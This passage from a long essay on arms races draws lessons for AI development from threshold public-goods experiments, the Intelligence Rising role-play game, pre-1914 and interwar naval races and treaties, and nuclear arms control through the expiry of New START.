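| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Each condition had ten groups, so these differences could partly be due to chance. Players mostly kept their promises. In the last three rounds, groups of equal players promised an average of €29.60 and paid €30.

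Inequality made cooperation difficult because the poor players gained nothing from dividing the remaining cost equally. They would end with €14, the same amount they could expect if nobody paid. Groups with rich and poor players succeeded when the rich paid more, and early payments by the rich were a good sign of later success. Among the poor players, 90% agreed that the rich should pay more, but only 62% of the rich did. A company or state that is behind in AI may have a similar reason to reject equal restraint, which would preserve the leader's advantage.

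Promises don't work on everyone. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected. Messages helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind, but determined free riders ignored them. Punishment gives a group some power over free riders. *Punish and Voice* found that punishment raised cooperation when players combined it with a signal of how they expected others to behave. That experiment didn't include a shared disaster, so it doesn't show that punishment would save a group close to one.

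#### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In Milinski's game, the players know exactly how much they must contribute to be safe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) did not let some groups know the exact amount. They divided 400 students into groups of ten, and each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every contributed chip earned each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions.

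When the players knew that they needed 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups avoided the disaster. All 10 groups avoided it when they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. But when the threshold could be between 100 and 200 chips, every group suffered the disaster, whether or not its members knew the size of the loss.

The value of one more chip explains this. With a known threshold of 150, a player who withholds an expensive chip that the group needs saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip lowers the risk of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player. Adding the ordinary return of €0.05, a chip that costs €1 brings its buyer €0.20 and the ten players together €2. Each player would therefore like the others to buy expensive chips but does better not to buy any, as in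 a prisoner's dilemma.

Theory also predicts that, with these payoffs, cooperation becomes worthwhile again only if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 more students.

| Chips needed to avoid disaster | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to be safe | Players who kept their pledges |
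|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed where the value of a chip fell below its price of €1. Even the six unsuccessful groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster, while nearly all the groups in the rows below had none. Players still contributed more than they would have out of pure self-interest, mostly in cheap chips. They used pledges to announce what they meant to do when the threshold was known or nearly known, but to persuade others to contribute when it was very uncertain.

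Later evidence offers only limited hope that better information partway through a game will prevent disaster. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round game. For most of them, the threshold could be anywhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly received a narrower range. A warning that placed the threshold between $108 and $132 increased cooperation but did not reliably prevent disaster, and a range of $84 to $156 was too wide to help. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did worst when players didn't know the probabilities of the possible thresholds.

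AI developers are in that last position, because they have no agreed probabilities for which level of capability would be catastrophic, and each can believe that its own next model is still below it. A "red line" in an agreement can help if developers accept that crossing it would be disastrous, but fear of disaster will do little to enforce a line they see as an arbitrary point in a wide range. For such cases, Barrett and Dannenberg propose deliberate enforcement, like the trade restrictions that supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

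### Role-playing an AI race

Simple games leave out espionage, elections and most of what governments can do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes a much freer game, Intelligence Rising. Players usually form four teams, two for states such as the United States and China and two for technology companies. In each turn, every team divides its research effort among AI technologies and chooses up to two other actions, which can be anything from a treaty offer to a cyberattack. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides the outcomes of these choices.

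Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though some conference games had up to 60. At least 39 included someone working, or training to work, in AI development or governance. Hosts included AI companies, universities, think tanks and insurers.

The facilitators identified twelve recurring patterns. Companies usually raced each other and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Players spied widely, and theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. As the race went on, companies tended to side with their home governments. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. In other games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, broadly as the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts.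 Disruptions to the supply of computer chips slowed development but did not stop it.

Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Teams usually cooperated only when a government forced them to, for example by taking over its companies or forming partnerships with them. Teams that had agreed to slow down found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

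These observations suggest what might happen, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the analysis. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. A facilitator who expects races to end in conflict could easily recognise that pattern, and could also help to bring it about. The facilitators had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for many of the others. Most players came through personal contacts in circles already interested in AI risk, and one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The paper describes the patterns with words such as "often" and "generally" instead of giving counts.

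### From players to boards and governments

Laboratory results transfer best when they show how a change in the rules affects behavior. The 56% rate of Unsafe play can't be used to forecast how AI companies will behave, because it depends on the size of the prize, the risk and the payoffs in each round. Barrett and Dannenberg's result is more useful because they correctly predicted where cooperation would collapse. Boards and governments have more time and better advice than students, but these advantages don't remove the temptation to let others make the sacrifices when the threshold for danger is uncertain.

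The experiments also bear on proposals for openness. In the race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran, players saw all of their rival's moves immediately, which is more than most arms-control inspectors could hope for. Players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. They could retaliate, but they could not talk, make promises or agree on what would count as a violation. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could exchange pledges, and nearly all of them kept their word when the threshold was known. The two games differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that seeing a rival's conduct is of limited use without an agreement about that conduct. AI companies describe a race with a prize for winning, a disaster that hits everyone and the chance to negotiate, and none of these laboratory games combines all three.

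Some differences between these experiments and real races are harder to remove by designing a better game. A participant decides alone and anonymously, while a chief executive answers to investors and a president to voters and generals. Participants also stand to lose €15, not a war or control of a powerful AI system. People might become much more careful when the stakes are that high, or they might refuse to believe the danger is real.

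That disbelief matters because participants in a laboratory cannot dispute the payoffs. They all receive the same instructions, which state the chance of a setback and the value of the prize. Company boards and governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much they would gain by winning. Experiments can show how people behave in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but not which of these games a board or government believes it is playing.

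## The naval arms races of 1898 to 1936

Governments seldom say which game they think they are playing, but historians can sometimes work it out from their archives. Records of the naval races before and between the world wars include secret memoranda, budget debates and exact counts of ships. Britain and Germany competed in battleships from 1898 to 1914 without agreeing to stop. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and the limits lasted until the end of 1936.

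### Germany's plan to catch up

In 1898 Britain had by far the largest navy in the world. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office, won a first navy law that year and a second in 1900, which roughly doubled the planned fleet to 38 battleships. In *The German Fleet* (1915), the British naval writer Archibald Hurd reprinted the memorandum that accompanied the second law. According to the memorandum, Germany's fleet did not have to match the strongest navy. It only had to be strong enough that an enemy who defeated it would be too weak afterward to protect its own position in the world.

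*The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), an internal draft by officials of the Imperial Naval Office, put the German battle fleet at one third of Britain's strength under the first navy law and two thirds under the second. The officials expected Britain to fall behind because it had so many old ships to replace and too few recruits. According to Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, Tirpitz reckoned that 60 German battleships would oblige Britain to have at least 90, more than it could pay for or crew. In 1910 the British government told Parliament that the German laws provided for 38 battleships and 20 armoured cruisers by 1920 (Hansard, 1910).

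The fleet also had a political purpose. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, describes it as a means of pressuring Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. A freeze at existing strengths would have defeated that purpose by leaving Germany at one third of Britain's strength.

### HMS Dreadnought and the British lead

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with turbine engines and ten 12-inch guns, when most battleships had four heavy guns. Dreadnoughts, as ships of the new type were called, made every older battleship less valuable, and Britain had the most older battleships. By Hurd's count, Britain had laid down 62 battleships and armoured cruisers between 1897 and 1905, and Germany 24. In early 1908 Britain had ten dreadnoughts built or under construction, and Germany had five.

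Britain probably could not have prevented the change by holding back, because an Italian designer had already proposed such a ship and Japan was planning something similar. Moving first gave Britain a head start and made the race more expensive for Germany, which was poorer and also had to enlarge the Kiel Canal. Seligmann points out that Tirpitz wanted to compete only in the number of ships, while Britain also made each new class bigger, faster and better armed.

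Germany adopted the new type in its navy law of 1906, which provided for three large ships a year. The law of 1908 raised this to four a year for the next four years. The table gives Hurd's figures for dreadnoughts, including the faster and more lightly armoured battlecruisers. It leaves out ships that British colonies paid for.

| Financial year | Laid down by Britain | Laid down by Germany |
|---|---|---|
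| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |

The falling British numbers up to 1908–09 were partly deliberate, because a new Liberal government wanted to spend less on arms and hoped other countries would follow. Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* records that Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament in July 1909 that Britain had laid down eight large ships in three years and Germany eleven. (His German total includes an older type of cruiser and a ship begun early.) He concluded that no country could restrain itself alone for long. Britain could hold back at little risk because it still had a large lead, but Germany had no reason to do the same while it was trying to close the gap.

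### The scare of 1909

In March 1909 McKenna asked Parliament for £35.1 million for the navy, £2.8 million more than the year before. The money would pay for work to begin on four dreadnoughts, and he wanted authority to order the parts for four more. His speech, in Hansard (1909), was mostly about Germany's capacity to build. Two years earlier Germany had hardly a slipway that could take a dreadnought, and now it had 14, with three more under construction. German firms could also make guns and armour for eight battleships a year, and McKenna had heard that they were already making them for ships not yet officially begun. Britain could no longer work out how soon German ships would be ready by counting the hulls on the slipways.

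McKenna thought Germany might have 13 dreadnoughts in 1911 and 17 by the spring of 1912. Britain would have 16, or 20 with the extra four. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, calculated that Germany could have 21 by then. The German government had promised not to speed up its programme and not to have 13 before the end of 1912, according to a question in Hansard (1909). It kept the second promise. The official completion dates in Hansard (1910) imply that Germany would have only nine dreadnoughts at the end of 1911. But McKenna could not confirm even those dates from British sources, and the promise had done little to calm Parliament because nobody could check it.

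Germany ordered one ship early after the shipbuilder Schichau asked for the contract to avoid laying off workers in Danzig. The British naval attaché in Berlin noticed, and in London the early order looked like the start of a secret acceleration in German shipbuilding.

In July the government confirmed the four extra ships. German acceleration was no longer its main argument, and it also cited new Italian and Austrian programmes. Hansard (1910) records that the navy's budget for 1910–11 rose to £40.6 million, a quarter more than two years before. Hurd, a hostile author writing in wartime, estimated Germany's naval spending over about fifteen years at £300 million, much of it borrowed. The spending did strain Germany's finances. Its national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908, and the Reichstag resisted new taxes. Britain raised taxes, which set off a constitutional crisis, and kept building.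 By August 1914 it had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction, and Germany had 26.

### Did both sides want to stop?

The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told Parliament in 1909 that Britain had asked Germany more than once about mutual reductions. Germany had answered that its programme depended only on its own needs, and that it would build no more if Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts and no fewer if Britain built none. Asquith inferred that there was no room for an agreement. That doesn't follow, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma would also build regardless of what its rival did, yet still prefer a joint limit to a race. Whether Germany preferred a joint limit depended on the ratio of German to British ships that the limit set.

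Britain wanted to save money while keeping a clear superiority, and Tirpitz wanted a fleet two thirds as strong as Britain's. Each side would have liked to spend less at its own preferred ratio, but up to about 1909 there was probably no ratio that both preferred to racing. For Germany, the race was closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma, at least as long as Tirpitz believed Britain would tire of it first.

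Successive German chancellors and most of the civilian foreign-policy elite wanted an agreement with Britain, but Bönker writes that Tirpitz could veto one. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin for talks. Germany was willing to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war that Germany had not started. Britain already had that superiority and saw no reason to make a promise that might separate it from France and Russia. Germany then passed another navy law.

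By this time the ratios were hardly the obstacle to an agreement. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, now in charge of the British navy, spoke of 16 British ships to 10 German ones, while Tirpitz's two-thirds ratio meant 15 to 10. Churchill also suggested a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start building a battleship. The German government thought the idea was nonsense, according to Maurer (2014).

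Maurer (1992), in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, argues that the race did resemble a prisoner's dilemma in those years, because leaders in both countries had concluded that they gained from reciprocal restraint. Bönker, by contrast, considers the later talk of naval holidays and limits pure propaganda. Germany's reduced battleship building after 1912 is weak evidence that either side was responding to the other's restraint. The 1908 law had provided for four battleships a year only until then, and Germany was moving money to its land forces because Russia's army was growing. Britain hardly slowed its own building.

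#### Was it a race, and did it cause the war?

Some historians of the Royal Navy doubt that Germany was ever Britain's main concern. They argue that France and Russia were the real threat, and that the navy used public alarm about Germany to get money from a reluctant Treasury. Seligmann rejects this view, noting that Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet by 1905, that British naval intelligence had been studying the German danger since about 1900, and that the 32 modern battleships ordered by 1914 all faced Germany. Bönker's dating reconciles much of the evidence. He finds that other threats drove British building until well after 1906, and that Germany became a primary concern only afterwards. On that account, Britain had barely begun to respond to the German buildup during its first eight years.

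Tirpitz, who built the German fleet and had reason to defend it, blamed German diplomacy and British hostility for the worsening relations in *England and the German Fleet* (1920). Bönker argues more carefully that the naval race was decided years before 1914 and did not cause the decision for war, but left both countries distrustful and made Britain readier to fight. Losing the race also added to the German elite's fear of decline, which he considers a necessary condition for Germany's brinkmanship in July 1914. If he is right, the race made Britain less safe even though Britain won it. One case cannot show whether arms races generally lead to war; that question requires statistical studies.

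### Five navies in Washington

A new race began among the victors of the First World War. The United States had started a programme to build a navy second to none, Japan was building towards a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain had ordered new ships in reply. All three had reasons to stop. Britain was deep in debt, Japan's navy took nearly a third of the government's budget, and Congress was unlikely to pay for everything the American navy had planned. If Congress had paid, Japan and Britain could not have outbuilt the United States, but the American government could not be sure it would get the money.

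The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 with a list of 66 battleships and battlecruisers, finished or unfinished, for the United States, Britain and Japan to scrap, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. After some bargaining over individual ships, the three countries, along with France and Italy, signed a treaty in February 1922 that limited their capital ship tonnage in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.75:1.75.

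| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Under the treaty, no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start one for ten years. The United States gave up ships on which it had already spent a great deal. One of them, the USS Washington, was launched five months before the treaty and became a gunnery target in 1924.

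Zagare's *Multilateral Arms Races* models a race among three states as a prisoner's dilemma and finds that even one extra competitor makes restraint much harder. All the states can still rationally pause if some of them would gain by pausing together. This condition is close to Schelling's idea of the smallest group that profits from restraint. In 1921 that group was small, as the United States, Britain and Japan owned most of the world's modern battleships. France and Italy could not afford a large programme, the peace treaty had disarmed Germany, and Russia was recovering from civil war, so no newcomer could take advantage of the pause.

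The treaty had no inspectors. The parties told one another when they began and finished each ship and how large it was. They could check the essentials themselves because a battleship took years to build, only a few yards could build one, and nobody could hide an extra one for long. In 1909 the British had worried about how soon Germany would finish its ships, but the exact completion date of a battleship matters much less when building one at all is a violation.

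#### Why Japan accepted less

Japan's naval staff wanted 70% of American strength, which it considered enough to defend the western Pacific, but Japan settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that it would give way, so Hughes could wait. In return for the lower ratio, Britain and the United States agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to attack Japan. Japan could therefore be fairly secure even with a smaller fleet. Britain had offered Germany no such compensation before 1914.

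### The race moves to cruisers

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a country could have. Cruisers are warships, smaller and faster than battleships, that navies used for scouting and for protecting or attacking trade. All five navies built cruisers up to the treaty's limits, which quickly became the standard design.

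A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to set limits on cruisers and failed within seven weeks. France and Italy stayed away. Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes, and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. A simple ratio had worked for battleships because all the navies wanted them for the same purpose. With cruisers, each country thought a fair limit was one that favoured the kind it needed.

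The London treaty of April 1930 fixed most of this. It divided cruisers into heavy and light classes by gun size. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, while Britain got the largest tonnage of light cruisers. The treaty also capped destroyers, gave the three countries equal tonnages of submarines and extended the pause in battleship building to 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new limits on cruisers.

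Designers kept looking for gaps in the treaties. The Washington rules did not count aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons, so Japan began building one, the Ryūjō, in 1929. The London treaty then closed that loophole. Japan next built light cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns and later refitted them with 8-inch guns, making them heavy cruisers.

This substitution weakened the agreement but did not make it worthless. The largest cruiser allowed was less than a third the size of a new battleship, so the navies were competing over cheaper and less powerful ships. The effect on aircraft carriers is more troubling. The Washington treaty put its tightest limits on battleships, the weapon that admirals valued most in 1922, but it let the United States and Japan finish some of their surplus battleship and battlecruiser hulls as carriers, which mattered more than battleships by the 1940s.

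### Why the system ended

The treaties divided the Japanese navy. One group of officers supported them because Japan could not win a building race against the United States. Their opponents considered the 60% ratio humiliating and dangerous. After the government accepted the London treaty over the naval staff's objections, a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and within a few years the navy had forced out many of the treaty's supporters.

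In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. It demanded naval equality at a new conference in London and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty that March, with clauses that let them build larger ships if outsiders did. The old limits expired on 31 December 1936.

The treaty system collapsed because Japan's leaders came to want control of East Asia more than they valued American restraint. The threat of American retaliation was materially as strong as ever, but it no longer deterred them. Japan had also stretched the rules, and several of its cruisers were over the weight limit, but this cheating did not cause the collapse. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship with 18-inch guns that was nearly twice as heavy as the old limit. Even a battleship's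 capabilities were harder to discover than its existence. Workers hid the Yamato behind screens, and American intelligence badly underestimated it.

### Battleships and AI models

Everyone could see that the USS Washington had been sunk, but nobody can prove that every copy of a trained AI model has been deleted, because a model is a file that its owner can copy in hours. Data centres are the nearest equivalent to the slipways and gun factories of 1909, but better methods can produce a more capable model on the same hardware. A limit on the largest training runs would probably shift effort to smaller models and better ways of using existing ones, much as the battleship limit shifted it to cruisers. Cruisers were less powerful than battleships, but these substitutes might be as powerful as the models they replaced.

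Of two other differences, one makes restraint easier for AI developers and the other makes it harder. A new battleship threatened the builder's rivals but not the builder, so the naval powers had no shared disaster to avoid apart from war. AI developers who fear losing control of their own systems have a motive for restraint that the admirals lacked. But battleships earned no revenue, and finance ministers in London, Tokyo and Washington all wanted fewer of them. Their treasuries saved money from the day the treaty took effect. An AI company that agrees to a pause gives up revenue and may lose the investors who pay for its data centres.

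## Nuclear and biological arms races

The people who built the first atomic bombs knew far less about their rival's progress than naval attachés, who could count the battleships a rival was building. They raced for more than two years against a German programme that had stalled.

### The Manhattan Project

The fear of a Nazi bomb started with scientists who had fled Europe. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) names Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain, and Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in America. Their fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for the German government. America's Manhattan Project became a new industry that cost about $2 billion. Germany never built anything similar. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans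 had concluded before 1943 that they would probably fail to make a bomb, and continued only with research.

Accounts differ on when the Allies learned that Germany would not get a bomb. According to an article from the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists knew by the summer of 1943, but they made little effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they did hear. Makhijani cites a status report from August 1943 in which the Americans still thought Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war dragged on. Preston (2017) writes that the Allies learned there was no threat only shortly before Germany surrendered.

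The disagreement is partly about how much evidence counts as knowledge. In 1943 the British could only infer that Germany was not building a bomb, because they had seen no sign of a large project. Better proof came in November 1944, when the Alsos Mission, an investigative unit sent by General Leslie Groves, found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Until then, even a small chance of a German bomb was a good reason to continue the Manhattan Project.

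Work on the atomic bomb did not slow down once deterring Germany was no longer a reason to build it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project to deter Hitler. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls hearing Groves say in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed for a few more months in case the Germans found a shortcut, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009). He resigned when he learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb long before. Hardly anyone else left, and Rotblat was not free to tell his colleagues why he was going.

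Fear of Germany explains why the Manhattan Project began, but by 1945 American leaders wanted the bomb whether or not anyone else was building one. The United States was still fighting Japan, officials like Groves were thinking about the Soviet Union, and nobody wanted to have spent $2 billion for nothing, so the work would have continued even if better intelligence had removed the fear of Germany.

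### The Baruch Plan and the hydrogen bomb

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors, and no great power could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy all atomic bombs first and settle the controls afterwards.

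Each side asked the other to take the risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up that monopoly with no way to check what the Soviet Union was building. The talks failed, and probably would have failed even without this problem, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort after Hiroshima to build a bomb and was getting American designs from spies.

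The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials then had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. A committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against it. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking other countries to promise not to develop one either. They argued that the promise needed no inspectors because a test could be detected from abroad, and that the United States could answer a violation with the atomic bombs it already had. The proposal met Jervis's condition for waiting, since the United States would have survived another country breaking the promise.

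President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, after his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build one too. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity and continued the work. If Sakharov was right, the proposed pledge would have failed. But he was not one of the decision-makers, and the United States never made the offer, so his claim was never tested.

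### Forty years of building

The table shows how many usable warheads each side had. The American figures from 1967 to 1990 come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The earlier American figures and most of the Soviet ones are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
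|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 11 | 0 |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,339 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 25,393 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 40,159 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 33,500 |
| 2026 | about 3,700 | about 4,400 |

The 1986 Soviet figure comes from HumanProgress' *Nuclear arsenals dwindle*, and the 1990 figure from the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Other counts put the Soviet peak at 45,000. Most of the difference probably comes from the roughly 4,300 retired Soviet warheads that Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) lists separately.

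Judging by these numbers, the two countries do not seem to have simply matched each other. Between 1955 and 1960 the United States added more than 17,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 1,400. After 1967 the American stockpile shrank while the Soviet one kept growing. Part of the American increase was a response to the large Soviet army in Europe, which the United States planned to stop with short-range nuclear weapons. The total is also a poor measure of quality, as the United States was replacing old bombs with more accurate missiles while its stockpile shrank.

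### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American officials twice believed that they were falling behind when they were ahead. In 1955, Soviet bombers flew over a Moscow air show in such numbers that American analysts expected several hundred of them by the end of the decade. The US Air Force used the forecast to get money for more bombers of its own. From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields and found far fewer bombers than the forecast had implied. The Soviet Union ended up with fewer than 200 long-range bombers, while the United States built more than 700 B-52s.

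The alarm about missiles followed in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik. Some official forecasts said it would have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this overestimate by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he could not explain why without revealing the U-2 flights, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, photographs from the new Corona satellites had helped bring the official estimate down to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, though the true number was four.

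Khrushchev's bluff badly harmed the Soviet Union. It helped persuade the United States to build quickly, and once the Americans learned the truth, they also knew how weak he was. He put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to close the real gap, which was in America's favour.

#### Did the rivalry drive the spending?

The United States continued its build-up after 1961, when misjudgement could no longer fully explain it, and had deployed 1,054 intercontinental missiles by 1967. Critics of the arms race have therefore long argued that its real causes were domestic. Each armed service wanted its own nuclear weapons, contractors wanted orders, and members of Congress wanted jobs in their districts. Eisenhower warned of the influence of this "military-industrial complex" as he left office. The Air Force asked for as many as 3,000 of the new Minuteman missiles, while some White House advisers thought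 a few hundred would be enough. By several later accounts, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, settled on about 1,000 because Congress would not have accepted fewer.

McNamara gave a different explanation in 1967. Missiles take years to build, so planners had to prepare for what the Soviet Union might have by the time new ones were ready. He said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so many missiles. The two accounts are compatible, because uncertainty allowed a wide range of forecasts and the services had strong reasons to prefer the alarming ones. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues in *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* that secrecy encourages worst-case planning and helps hardliners exaggerate threats.

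In the late 1960s American analysts made the opposite mistake and forecast too few Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970. Harold Brown, then defence secretary, complained in 1979 that the Soviet Union built when the United States built and also when it cut. His complaint suggests that domestic pressures, or a wish for superiority, influenced Moscow too. If they drove the Soviet programme regardless of what the United States did, American restraint would have had little effect on it.

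### How restraint became possible

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Satellites made the agreements possible, because each side could count the other's missile silos and submarines without sending inspectors. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or to hide launchers from them.

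By limiting missile defences, the ABM Treaty removed one reason to build more missiles. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles could attack first and expect to survive the weakened retaliation, so its rival would respond by building more. Suppose a country thinks it can deter an attack if 200 of its warheads would get through. If its rival has 1,000 interceptors that each stop one warhead, the country needs 1,200 warheads. If the rival has only 100 interceptors, the limit that applied from 1974, it needs 300.

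By 1972 the Soviet Union had also roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze no longer required the Soviets to accept inferiority, as it had in 1946. Both sides had submarines that could retaliate after any attack, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war, and satellites would have revealed cheating on a larger scale.

The agreements limited what satellites could count, such as missile silos, but satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried. The race moved to warheads as both countries fitted several to each missile, and the Soviet stockpile nearly tripled between 1972 and 1986. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, point out that later treaties also left gaps, since they did not require anyone to destroy warheads and did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage.

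The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, visited its bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one of its missile factories for 13 years. Earlier Soviet governments had rejected such inspections as espionage. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them because he wanted to end the rivalry and save money. The complete ban also made the inspectors' work easier, since they had to find only one banned missile to prove a violation.

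The deepest nuclear cuts followed the political change rather than any advance in verification. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of most of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 to 13,708 warheads in one year. The United States later helped pay for Russia to dismantle warheads. Leaders who no longer expected an attack could cut their arsenals on trust, much as an assurance game would predict, and the contractors and military services that had driven the spending could not stop them.

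### After New START

The last of the treaties, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to The Signal's *Trump calls for new nuclear arms treaty as New START expires* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest arsenals had no agreed caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026).

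President Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits informally for another year. President Trump at first called this a good idea but never formally replied, and he said he wanted a better treaty. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Russia then promised to respect the limits for as long as the United States did. This is a simple form of conditional cooperation, but the two sides now have less information to base it on. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, note that the treaty's official figures on deployed forces have disappeared from public debate.

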